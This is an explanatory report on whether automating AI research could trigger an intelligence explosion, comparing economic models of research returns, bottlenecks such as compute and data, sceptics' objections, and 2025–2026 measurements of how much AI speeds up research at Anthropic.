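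Later estimates are a little higher. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculate that if r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

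Full automation would also speed up research whatever the value of r. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's current compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI needed about as much compute to run as today's models. Eth and Davidson put the doubling time of AI software at about six months and guessed that such a workforce might cut it to a month or two. Whether progress would keep accelerating after this one-time jump depends on r.

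With a first doubling of one month and an r of 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last. The software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in just under a year, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to today's yearly progress from software and hardware together. So even if progress slows after full automation, change could be very rapid for a year or so, and someone living through it might reasonably call it a takeoff. With the same first doubling but an r of 3, each doubling takes only 63 per cent as long as the last, and the fifth lasts less than five days.

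### How far an explosion could go

r must eventually fall, however high it starts, because there is a limit to what a fixed number of chips can do. Eth and Davidson saw no reason why that limit should lie just above human ability. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to estimate how much progress would happen first. Their simulation has four main inputs: the initial jump in speed, r, the distance to the limits, and the loss from many researchers working at the same time.

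Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60 per cent chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten. A year of progress here means as much as better software and more compute together have recently produced in a year, but in an explosion it would come from software alone. If effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, three years of progress means making the software a thousand times as efficient. Ten years means making it ten billion times as efficient, which is why the limits matter so much for the longer figure.

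A large efficiency gain can make AIs faster and more capable as well as more numerous. Davidson and Houlden quote researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of what a millionfold gain might bring. A developer might start with 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. It might end with 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person and surpassing the best human expert by three times the gap between that expert and a typical one.

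The limits are the weakest part of the estimate. One author explained in a LessWrong discussion of the paper that they had asked various people how efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain, and by how much. The author agreed with critics that the range should have been much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. The two percentages are best read as the opinion of two people who have thought hard about the question and who say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

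### Feedback loops and their strength

Estimates of r describe a world in which AI already does all the research. In September 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examined how close today's mix of people and AI is to self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without more people or compute.

Tom Cunningham and colleagues built their model from elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. In a feedback loop, a change passes through several steps and returns to where it started. The strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities along the way. If there are several loops, their strengths add up.

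The simplest version has two loops. In the first, more efficient algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models find new improvements faster. In the second, more efficient algorithms affect the search directly, usually because the easiest improvements have already been found. If a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and each 1 per cent gain in capability raises the speed of discovery by 0.3 per cent, the first loop has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. With a direct effect of 0.2, the total is 0.8.

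Progress accelerates only if the total exceeds 1. Constant percentage growth requires the amount discovered each year to rise in proportion to efficiency, so a total of 1 gives exponential growth and 0.8 gives a slowdown. If models improved at research until each 1 per cent gain in capability raised the speed of discovery by 0.45 per cent, the total would reach 1.1 and progress would accelerate. The earlier equation is a special case, with a direct effect of 1 − β and an effect of λ through the loop of AI researchers. Their sum exceeds 1 exactly when r exceeds 1.

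Progress can also feed back through the economy. Better models earn more money, which the developer spends on chips and data to make the next models better. Cunningham and colleagues expect such loops to be slower than the software loop, but they add to its effect, so they could keep progress accelerating when the software loop is too weak to do it alone.

### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues needed three numbers to estimate how strong the software loop is now. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which makes the return to research, r, about 1. They estimated the effect of efficiency on capability from the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) against training compute, which implies that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They had almost no evidence for the third number, the effect of capability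 on research, so they calculated how large it would have to be for progress to keep accelerating.

If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency has to double research effort to produce the next one. A doubling of efficiency adds only 4.5 ECI points, so each point has to raise research productivity by roughly 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research roughly 15 per cent more productive.

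The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic staff said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. A rate of 15 per cent per point would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

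Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Research output also rises by less than people's speed at their own tasks, because research needs compute as well as labour. For both reasons, 9 per cent seems too high, so the loop was probably too weak on average over those 16 points.

But an average can hide a recent rise. If Claude gave engineers no benefit for the first 8 of the 16 points and the whole fourfold gain came in the last 8, each of those last 8 points added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect is probably increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

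The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that run from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for everything developers do to improve a model. If the tenfold estimate is right and research effort still tripled each year, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent per point, and even the average of 9 per cent is enough. With the 1.5-fold estimate, the threshold is about 42 per cent and the loop falls far short.

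### More tasks and cheaper work

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli objects to models in which enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong researcher. In such a model, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary.

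AI can then improve in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all, and in efficiency, which is how much of that work it does with a given amount of compute. Doing a task better counts as efficiency, because Tadepalli treats one excellent result as equivalent to several adequate ones. The numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed.

AI research keeps accelerating only if AI's capability and efficiency both improve fast enough, and the slower of the two limits the pace. If AI does the same tasks with less and less compute but never learns new ones, research eventually has to wait for people to do the rest. If it learns new tasks but doesn't become more efficient, the developer has to spread the same chips over more work. The amount of AI labour then stays the same while ideas get harder to find, so progress slows.

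Tadepalli measures each with a ratio like r. Efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour becomes twice as cheap in compute when cumulative research effort doubles once. The rates here are continuous, so a rate of 0.69 a year means one doubling a year:

efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The 0.92 is the yearly growth in efficiency, and the 0.86 is the yearly growth in staff at leading AI companies, or about 2.4-fold.

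Estimating capability returns takes an extra step, because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon and assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Long tasks become rarer according to a power law fitted to METR's tasks, so each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to more compute, which the model holds fixed.

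Whether AI research keeps accelerating depends on the ceiling on research, meaning how much people and AI could do together if AI labour were unlimited. This ceiling rises steeply as the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks, because all the researchers can concentrate on the remaining tasks and plentiful AI work partly makes up for what people can't get done. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once, and the best estimate is 3.45.

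Both figures are above 1, so the central estimates imply an explosion, but the efficiency return exceeds 1 by only 7 per cent. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of them. In 37 per cent only the capability return did, in 7 per cent only the efficiency return did, and in 7 per cent neither did. Tadepalli stresses that the 49 per cent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. It depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs and on a model that leaves out, among other things, the compute that experiments need.

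The capability estimate is less reliable than it looks. Tadepalli fitted the power law to the 15 METR tasks longer than four hours that people had completed. Including tasks longer than one hour lowers capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4. The assumption of a sharp cut-off is also too simple, since GPT-5 always succeeded at some two-hour tasks and always failed at others.

The efficiency estimate is even less certain. Half its weight goes to the falling price of running freely available models at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, after allowing for better chips. The other half is divided equally among three estimates of how much less compute training needs. The price trend alone would put efficiency returns at about 1.4. One of the training estimates counts only the gains that don't depend on a model's size, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 2.6-fold over eleven years.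 That estimate alone would put efficiency returns at about 0.1. An average of figures so far apart could fall on either side of 1, and 1.07 is too close to 1 to show which side the true value is on.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given score falls about 13-fold a year, but this can't settle the question, because the cost also falls when chips get cheaper, when companies accept lower profits, and when developers spend more on training so that a small model can do the work of a large one. With a fixed number of chips, these savings would largely disappear.

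### Why the two papers differ

Cunningham and colleagues found a loop with just over half the strength it needs, while Tadepalli found conditions very close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much a slightly better model helps researchers now, when people still do much of the work. Tadepalli estimated where the process would eventually lead if AI kept taking over tasks and getting cheaper at recent rates. Both papers could be right, since the loop could easily be too weak today and strong enough later.

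They also used different evidence. The 9 per cent comes from what engineers said about their own productivity, and Tadepalli's figures come from task lengths, prices and the growth of company staff. Cunningham and colleagues put all of an AI model's usefulness into a single capability score, so rapid growth in ability could make up for slow growth in efficiency, which Tadepalli's model doesn't allow.

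Both results depend heavily on how fast AI becomes more efficient at a fixed level of performance. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, Tadepalli's efficiency returns would be about 2.7, and the threshold in the other paper would fall below the 9 per cent already estimated. If it grew only 1.5-fold a year, efficiency returns would be about 0.5 and the threshold would be 42 per cent, so neither paper would predict acceleration. (The papers measure efficiency in running and in training a model respectively, but most estimates of the two are similar.) Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. An explosion never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it happened in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

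AI companies could measure this rate directly by giving successive models the same set of real research tasks and recording how much compute each needs to do them equally well. They would also have to report how much their research effort had grown, because even fast progress would mean low returns if effort had grown faster still. To find out whether the loop is already strong enough, they would need to test how much more research their staff get done with a new model than with the previous one, preferably by assigning the models at random. Companies have published almost none of these numbers.

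### Whether AGI is a threshold

Eth and Davidson start their model at the moment when AI can do all AI research, which makes full automation look like a threshold. But people wouldn't stop mattering all at once. Suppose human effort H and AI effort, which rises with A, combine by multiplication, with AI's contribution given a weight of a:

R = H^(1−a) · A^a

Putting this into the research equation shows that progress accelerates when a·r is greater than 1. With an r of 2, AI's weight has to pass 50 per cent. With an r of 1.2 it has to pass 83 per cent, and with an r of 0.8 even full automation isn't enough. If r is above 1, progress therefore starts to sustain its own acceleration before AI can do every task, and automating the last task isn't a separate threshold.

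Multiplying human and AI effort favours AI, because it assumes that enough AI work can make up for any shortage of human work. If it can't, and AI's share of the tasks stops rising at 90 per cent, the remaining 10 per cent eventually limits overall progress. In Tadepalli's model, progress can accelerate without end even though AI never takes over every task, as long as its share keeps rising fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues' condition doesn't require full automation either, since it depends only on the strength of the feedback loops.

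In all these models, AGI is a point on a continuous path, and acceleration depends on how quickly AI takes over research and how much progress that research produces. The loop requires AI to do only AI research, while AGI in the strict sense can also do law, medicine and nearly every other kind of intellectual work. Acceleration could therefore begin well before AGI. AGI could also arrive while r is below 1, in which case progress would jump to a higher speed and then gradually slow.

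These models could be missing a real threshold. Tadepalli treats an AI that is better than any person at choosing what to work on as just a more efficient AI, and admits that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgment. All these estimates come from the past relation between effort and progress, which would be a poor guide to future progress if such judgment found ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would have found.

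## What could slow or stop a takeoff

Some obstacles to a takeoff would matter much more than others. Suppose AI does all AI research, r is 1.2 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4 months. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain, then take 23 months. If a scarce input lowered r to 0.8, the same gain would take 81 months, and each doubling would take longer than the one before. If r stayed at 1.2 but a fixed chore added a month to every doubling, the gain would take 33 months, but progress would still accelerate. If the chips allowed at most a thousandfold gain, progress would be as fast as in the first case for 23 months and then stop.

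A brake can prevent or delay acceleration, and a ceiling can end it. Someone who expects no takeoff at all must believe either that a brake will keep r below 1 or that the ceiling is not far above today's AI.

### Compute for experiments

A shortage of compute could slow a takeoff, because AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. If AI provides a thousand times as much thinking but the number of chips stays the same, each hour of thought has a thousandth as much compute for testing. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. A researcher who picks the ten best experiments instead of running a hundred is substituting thought for compute. But when an idea can be tested only in a large training run, thought and compute are complements, and adding researchers only leaves more ideas waiting to be tested.

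The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this. It is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. The table shows how much research output grows if thinking and compute are equally important, both start at 1, and only thinking increases:

| σ | 100 times as much thinking | A million times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 |

A σ of 0.5 gives the harmonic mean that Benjamin Jones uses for research, so output can't more than double. Software progress could then accelerate on a fixed number of chips only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. If they did, a human team of constant size could have set off an explosion without AI. If σ is above 1, acceleration requires only that r is above 1.

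In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should respond by buying far more compute per employee. The estimate was 2.58, which means that each time the price of compute halved relative to wages, companies used about six times as much of it per employee. By this measure, compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

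Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest models, instead of by the number of operations. Using the same 27 yearly observations, they estimated σ at −0.10. σ cannot be negative in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

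The answer flips because the price of a large experiment can rise while the price of compute falls. If an operation costs half as much as before but the largest training run has grown tenfold, an experiment near that size costs five times as much. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. They were choosing compute over people if the relevant price was falling, but if it was rising, they were paying more because they couldn't do without the experiments.

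Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had almost no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training, every year. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, although that number is one of the two inputs in their second model, and they warn that the second model's result could be badly wrong. The first model's result fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute costs differently, just below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes. Compute per employee also rose over the decade, whereas an explosion would lower it by putting millions of artificial researchers on the same chips, which no company has tried.

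The choice between the two models depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. The transformer is evidence for the pessimistic model, since much of its advantage appears only at scale. But researchers can extrapolate to some extent, and if tests at a thousandth of full size are informative enough, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one large run. An AI that kept getting better at extrapolating would in effect get more and more experiments from the same chips. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that an easy way to improve it is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

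A shortage of training compute could also create a ceiling. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues suppose that capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T like this:

C = min(A, T) · T

If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until the developer gets more compute. Real algorithms are unlikely to hit such a hard limit, but AI researchers could still invent methods that their company has too few chips to use.

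### The time it takes to train a model

A better training method doesn't make the AI systems doing research smarter until someone trains a model with it. If training takes three months, a developer can produce at most four generations of models a year, however quickly it finds better methods. As Ord showed, growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless the time each generation takes shrinks toward zero.

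Tom Davidson argues in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that retraining would slow an explosion but not prevent it. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute needed for training, so a developer can use part of each gain to finish the next model sooner. If every generation makes training four times as efficient, the developer can use a factor of two to improve the model and the other factor of two to halve the training time. The runs then take 3 months, 1.5 months, 0.75 months and so on, for a total of less than six months, but only half of each gain, measured in doublings, goes into capability. Developers can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, for example with more reinforcement learning.

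Some steps, such as safety tests and repairs to broken hardware, won't keep getting shorter. If they take two weeks per generation, there can be no more than 26 generations a year, which rules out a singularity in the strict sense. But if each generation doubled efficiency, 26 of them would multiply it by about 67 million. Retraining time therefore delays a takeoff, most noticeably at the start, but is a poor reason to expect none.

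### Research judgement

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty (2026) compare AI research to picking apples. AI agents quickly pick the low apples, which are the easier improvements, and leave the higher ones to people, who are slower but can reach further. One agent might achieve as much as a person does in a month, but two agents would achieve less than two people because both agents go after the same easy improvements. A company with a million copies of a model would then exhaust those improvements sooner without reaching any harder ones. A better model would reach some of the harder ones, and then progress would slow again.

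Experience up to spring 2026 fits this well. In March the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent spend about two days improving the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes, and the roughly 20 that helped together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 per cent. Karpathy called the changes real but not groundbreaking. In the nanoGPT contest, one AI contribution replaced slow code with faster library calls and another merged two operations on the chip, each saving about 1 per cent of training time. Muon, a training method that people had invented for the same contest, saved 21 per cent, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it.

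Whether progress slows as the easy discoveries run out depends on how quickly AI agents become able to make harder ones. The matrix-multiplication exponent had barely moved in decades of human work when OpenAI's model lowered it in October, so this was not an easy discovery. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also cites some direct evidence about judgement, an Anthropic comparison of how well people and Claude make AI research decisions. Mythos Preview beat the human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. However, the test is Anthropic's own, and a model could do well on it without being able to invent something like Muon.

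If the easy improvements that agents find help developers build agents that can find harder ones, progress will be uneven but can still accelerate. If only people can give agents that ability, running more copies of the agents won't help, and AI research can't speed up for long without more or better human researchers. The early evidence suggests that agents were mostly finding easy improvements, but it doesn't show that they will always need people to find the hard ones.

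### Data

A shortage of training data could also slow a takeoff. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the optimists' plan to get around this. AI would first automate its own research and then, within months, produce synthetic data and practice environments for the next generation. Doubters reply that better data has always come from the outside world.

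*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study that compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. This weakens the case for a takeoff driven by clever algorithms less than it first appears to, because most of the improvement in the data came from better filtering and better methods of generating synthetic text. Machine learning researchers do this work without being experts in anything else, so an AI that could replace them could do it too.

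Gains from data filtering may soon run out, since Cunningham and colleagues think it gives a one-time boost. They are more hopeful about the data and exercises that developers use after pretraining, which AI could help produce. This works best where a program can check the result. A model can't practise running a hospital a million times in a day, as it can with programming, and nobody has written down most of what a good hospital manager knows.

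Patel replies that better learning algorithms tend to be useful everywhere. The transformer also turned out to be good at generating images. Reasoning models first worked on school mathematics and simple programs, and are now useful in many fields. An algorithm that could master an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person would probably need less data in other fields as well. Today's models can't do this, and until they can, a shortage of data is more likely to keep a takeoff narrow than to prevent one. AI could become far better at AI research within months while progress in fields with little data takes years.

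### Chips, power and money

During an intelligence explosion that lasted less than a year, a developer would have to rely mostly on chips it already had, because chip factories and power stations take years to build. Those chips would already have electricity, so a shortage of new power stations wouldn't stop the explosion. Hardware would limit the explosion through the number of experiments those chips could run.

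If r is below 1, hardware matters much more, because progress slows down unless the supply of chips keeps growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar improves only about 1.49-fold a year, so keeping up that pace requires spending on chips to grow roughly 2.2-fold a year, reaching about 50 times today's level after five years. The economy may not grow fast enough to pay for this, which the paper calls running "out of GDP".

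A shortage of money could slow a takeoff. AI companies pay for much of their research with outside investment rather than revenue, and a company whose investors lost confidence might have to cut back within months. But fast progress in software could ease the shortage by raising revenue.

Local opposition is already delaying new data-centre capacity in the United States. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026, and over three years it led to the cancellation of projects worth $85 billion. Those cancellations don't affect chips that are already running. A government that noticed an intelligence explosion in time could halt it much faster by ordering the company to stop its research.

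In a note published by METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham list reasons an acceleration could fade, including shortages of data and compute and AI becoming good only at research. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming. That judgment carries some weight coming from Whitfill, because half of his results with Wu suggest that a shortage of compute would stop an intelligence explosion.

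### Intelligence in its environment

Some sceptics think the idea of an intelligence explosion misunderstands how intelligence works. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that no mind is intelligent on its own. A human brain needs a body, a language, tools and the accumulated knowledge of a civilisation, and a child who grows up without them doesn't become a scientist. He argued that a much better brain in the same surroundings would soon be limited by them, and pointed out that many people with exceptional IQs never achieve anything remarkable.

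Chollet's objection is a good one against a single program that rewrites its own code in isolation, but it is weaker against a company that runs millions of copies of a model, with tools and with most of what people have written as training material. Those copies already have much of the environment that Chollet says a mind needs. They can't quickly get more chips, though, so for AI research his objection is largely about the limited compute for experiments.

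Chollet also argues that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which lead to more discoveries. Yet science has progressed at a roughly constant pace while the number of scientists has grown exponentially. In Chollet's judgment, physics advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950.

But progress in AI software would produce more researchers, which progress in physics and computer chips did not. Chollet also said that mathematics wasn't advancing much faster than in 1920. That was reasonable in 2017, but mathematics sped up sharply in 2026, once machines could do much of the proving. The steady pace of science is therefore much better evidence about research by people than about research by machines.

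In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and expects bottlenecks, physical limits and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas to hinder self-improvement. Thorstad argues that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance. In chess, for example, each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of rating points.

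The ECI similarly rises by about 4.5 points with each doubling of training compute or efficiency. But linear gains can still be fast. If software efficiency doubled every month, the score would rise by 54 points a year, compared with about 15 now. Thorstad's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. Anyone who predicts an explosion has to show that r will stay above 1 for long enough, and the existing estimates are too uncertain to show this.

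Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, similarly argued that a "complexity brake" makes further progress harder as scientists learn more about intelligence. *Lossy self-improvement* applies this to AI research and adds that assigning more agents to a problem leads to more repetition and loss. Both effects are probably real, but the growth equation already includes them as β and λ. They lower r, but their existence alone doesn't establish whether it falls below 1.

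### How far the loop falls short

Ramez Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam's chart of the loop links to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their figures give a much smaller gap. Their threshold of 15 per cent per ECI point is about 1.7 times the 9 per cent they estimate so far.

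A more cautious reading of the same paper leads to Naam's range. The 9 per cent treats the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported as a fourfold gain in research, although research also needs compute. One estimate that the paper cites attributes about a third of the cost of training models to researchers' salaries. If labour therefore has a weight of one-third, a gain of g in people's productivity raises research output by only g^(1/3). Spread over the 16 ECI points of the comparison, the gain per point and the resulting gap are

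gain per point = ln(g) / (3 × 16)

gap = 0.15 / gain per point

If AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive (g = 4), each point adds 2.9 per cent and the loop would need to be 5.2 times stronger. If the staff overestimated and the true g was 2, each point adds 1.4 per cent and the loop would need to be 10.4 times stronger. Naam's range is therefore about what we should expect if g was between 2 and 4 and compute mattered as much as its cost suggests.

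Newer evidence points to a smaller gap. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the increase to AI. On that estimate, AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's best public ECI score rose by about 16 points between September 2025 and June 2026. If AI's effect compounded over those points, each point made progress about 3.7 per cent faster, which gives a gap of about 4.

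The gap could be smaller still. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, so better methods must account for most of the speed-up. If methods had previously produced half of all progress, AI must have sped up progress in methods about 2.6 times to raise the overall pace 1.8 times, which makes the gap about 2.5. But Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of the acceleration falls from 2 to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. If AI again accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the first calculation gives a gap of nearly 9, well within Naam's range.

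These figures are rough because METR relied on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The figures still count against one of Naam's supporting arguments, which Smith (2026) summarises in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* as the lack of any sign that AI progress is accelerating. Smith also describes an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that progress has sped up but find that each unit of it requires more resources than the last. This is compatible with an explosion as long as research effort grows faster than the difficulty of making progress.

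On all these estimates the loop is still too weak to sustain itself, as Naam argues, but on the central figures it falls short by a factor of perhaps 2.5 to 4 rather than 5 to 10. This gap is based on AI's average effect over about 16 points, and the latest models could have a larger effect. Naam also acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

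## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

In autumn 2026, each engineer at Anthropic contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. An outside assessment found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. All three figures could be right, because they measure different things.

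### From lines of code to better models

Four quantities are easy to confuse. Code output is how much code people and AI write. Researcher uplift is how much more a researcher gets done with AI than without it. Research speed is how quickly a company finds better methods. The pace of capability progress is how quickly the company's models improve, which depends on the compute used to train them as well as research speed.

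Suppose AI lets a company's researchers do twice as much work, but the company has no more chips for experiments than before. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, cites a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which research speed is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling the labour makes research 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. If better methods produce half of all capability progress and growth in training compute produces the other half, the models improve only 23 per cent faster ((1.46 + 1)/2 = 1.23). That gain fades unless labour keeps growing, because researchers find the easiest improvements first.

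Kwa used similar reasoning to estimate researchers' uplift from a rise in code output. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging 8 times as much code as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and code and other work combine by multiplication, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The estimate changes little if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved time to other tasks, so they must have become about 23 times faster at coding to produce 8 times as much code, and their uplift is 2.75. If it is a very good substitute, they will have spent nearly all their time coding, so they need to be only about 4 times as fast, and their uplift is 3.07.

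The table continues both calculations to the pace of capability progress. The last row uses the 45-fold figure from Anthropic's October securities filing, which *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) reported:

| Starting point | Researcher uplift | Research speed | Pace of capability progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the labour | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 8 times the code | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
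| 45 times the code | 6.7 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

The last row is close to the outside assessment's result, but this is partly luck. The two code figures have different baselines, and if both are accurate, code output rose more than fivefold between the second and third quarters. Much of the extra code was probably longer than necessary or not very useful.

Kwa gives reasons to expect this. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. People also use AI to write things they would never have written by hand, such as a chart of how the tasks in a project depend on one another. They may also write more code because it has become fun. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* accepts that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". On the other hand, Kwa's calculation assumes that AI helps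 only with code. Kwa's best guess for uplift from coding agents in mid-2026 was about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

The share of code that AI writes is even less informative. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in October 2025 that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, because AI makes it easy to write code of little value.

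### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

The best way to measure how much AI speeds up work is to choose at random which tasks people may use it for. METR did this between February and June 2025 with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. It found that tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI, even though they believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

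The slowdown is out of date. It applied to early-2025 tools and to people who knew their own code extremely well, and Kwa attributes part of their misjudgement to inexperience with AI. But the misjudgement shows that people can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all, not just about how much.

METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but by February 2026 it had concluded that the results were unreliable. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If the developers who gained most from AI were the most likely to refuse, the trial would understate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

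The follow-up therefore can't show how much faster developers had become. Their refusal to work without AI is some evidence that it had become useful, although they might also have refused because AI makes the work more pleasant. These trials get harder to run as the tools improve, so researchers have had to rely more on surveys just as accurate figures have become more important.

In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how AI had changed both their speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the question. This difference makes sense, because people who can work faster also do jobs that weren't worth doing before. The respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was finding that AI slowed developers down. The survey and the trial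 covered different groups, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they do give a reason to doubt the later figures too.

Anthropic's own surveys have the same weakness. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and judged that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that the later claim of a fourfold gain, if taken literally, would mean Anthropic valued its AI as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour without AI. Redwood Research thought in April that this was very unlikely.

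The claim that staff were 12 times faster in October comes from informal emoji polls on the company's Slack. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, and why. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied the company's internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. The data included scores for unreleased Anthropic models, but METR did not test those models itself.

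The main measurement was Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

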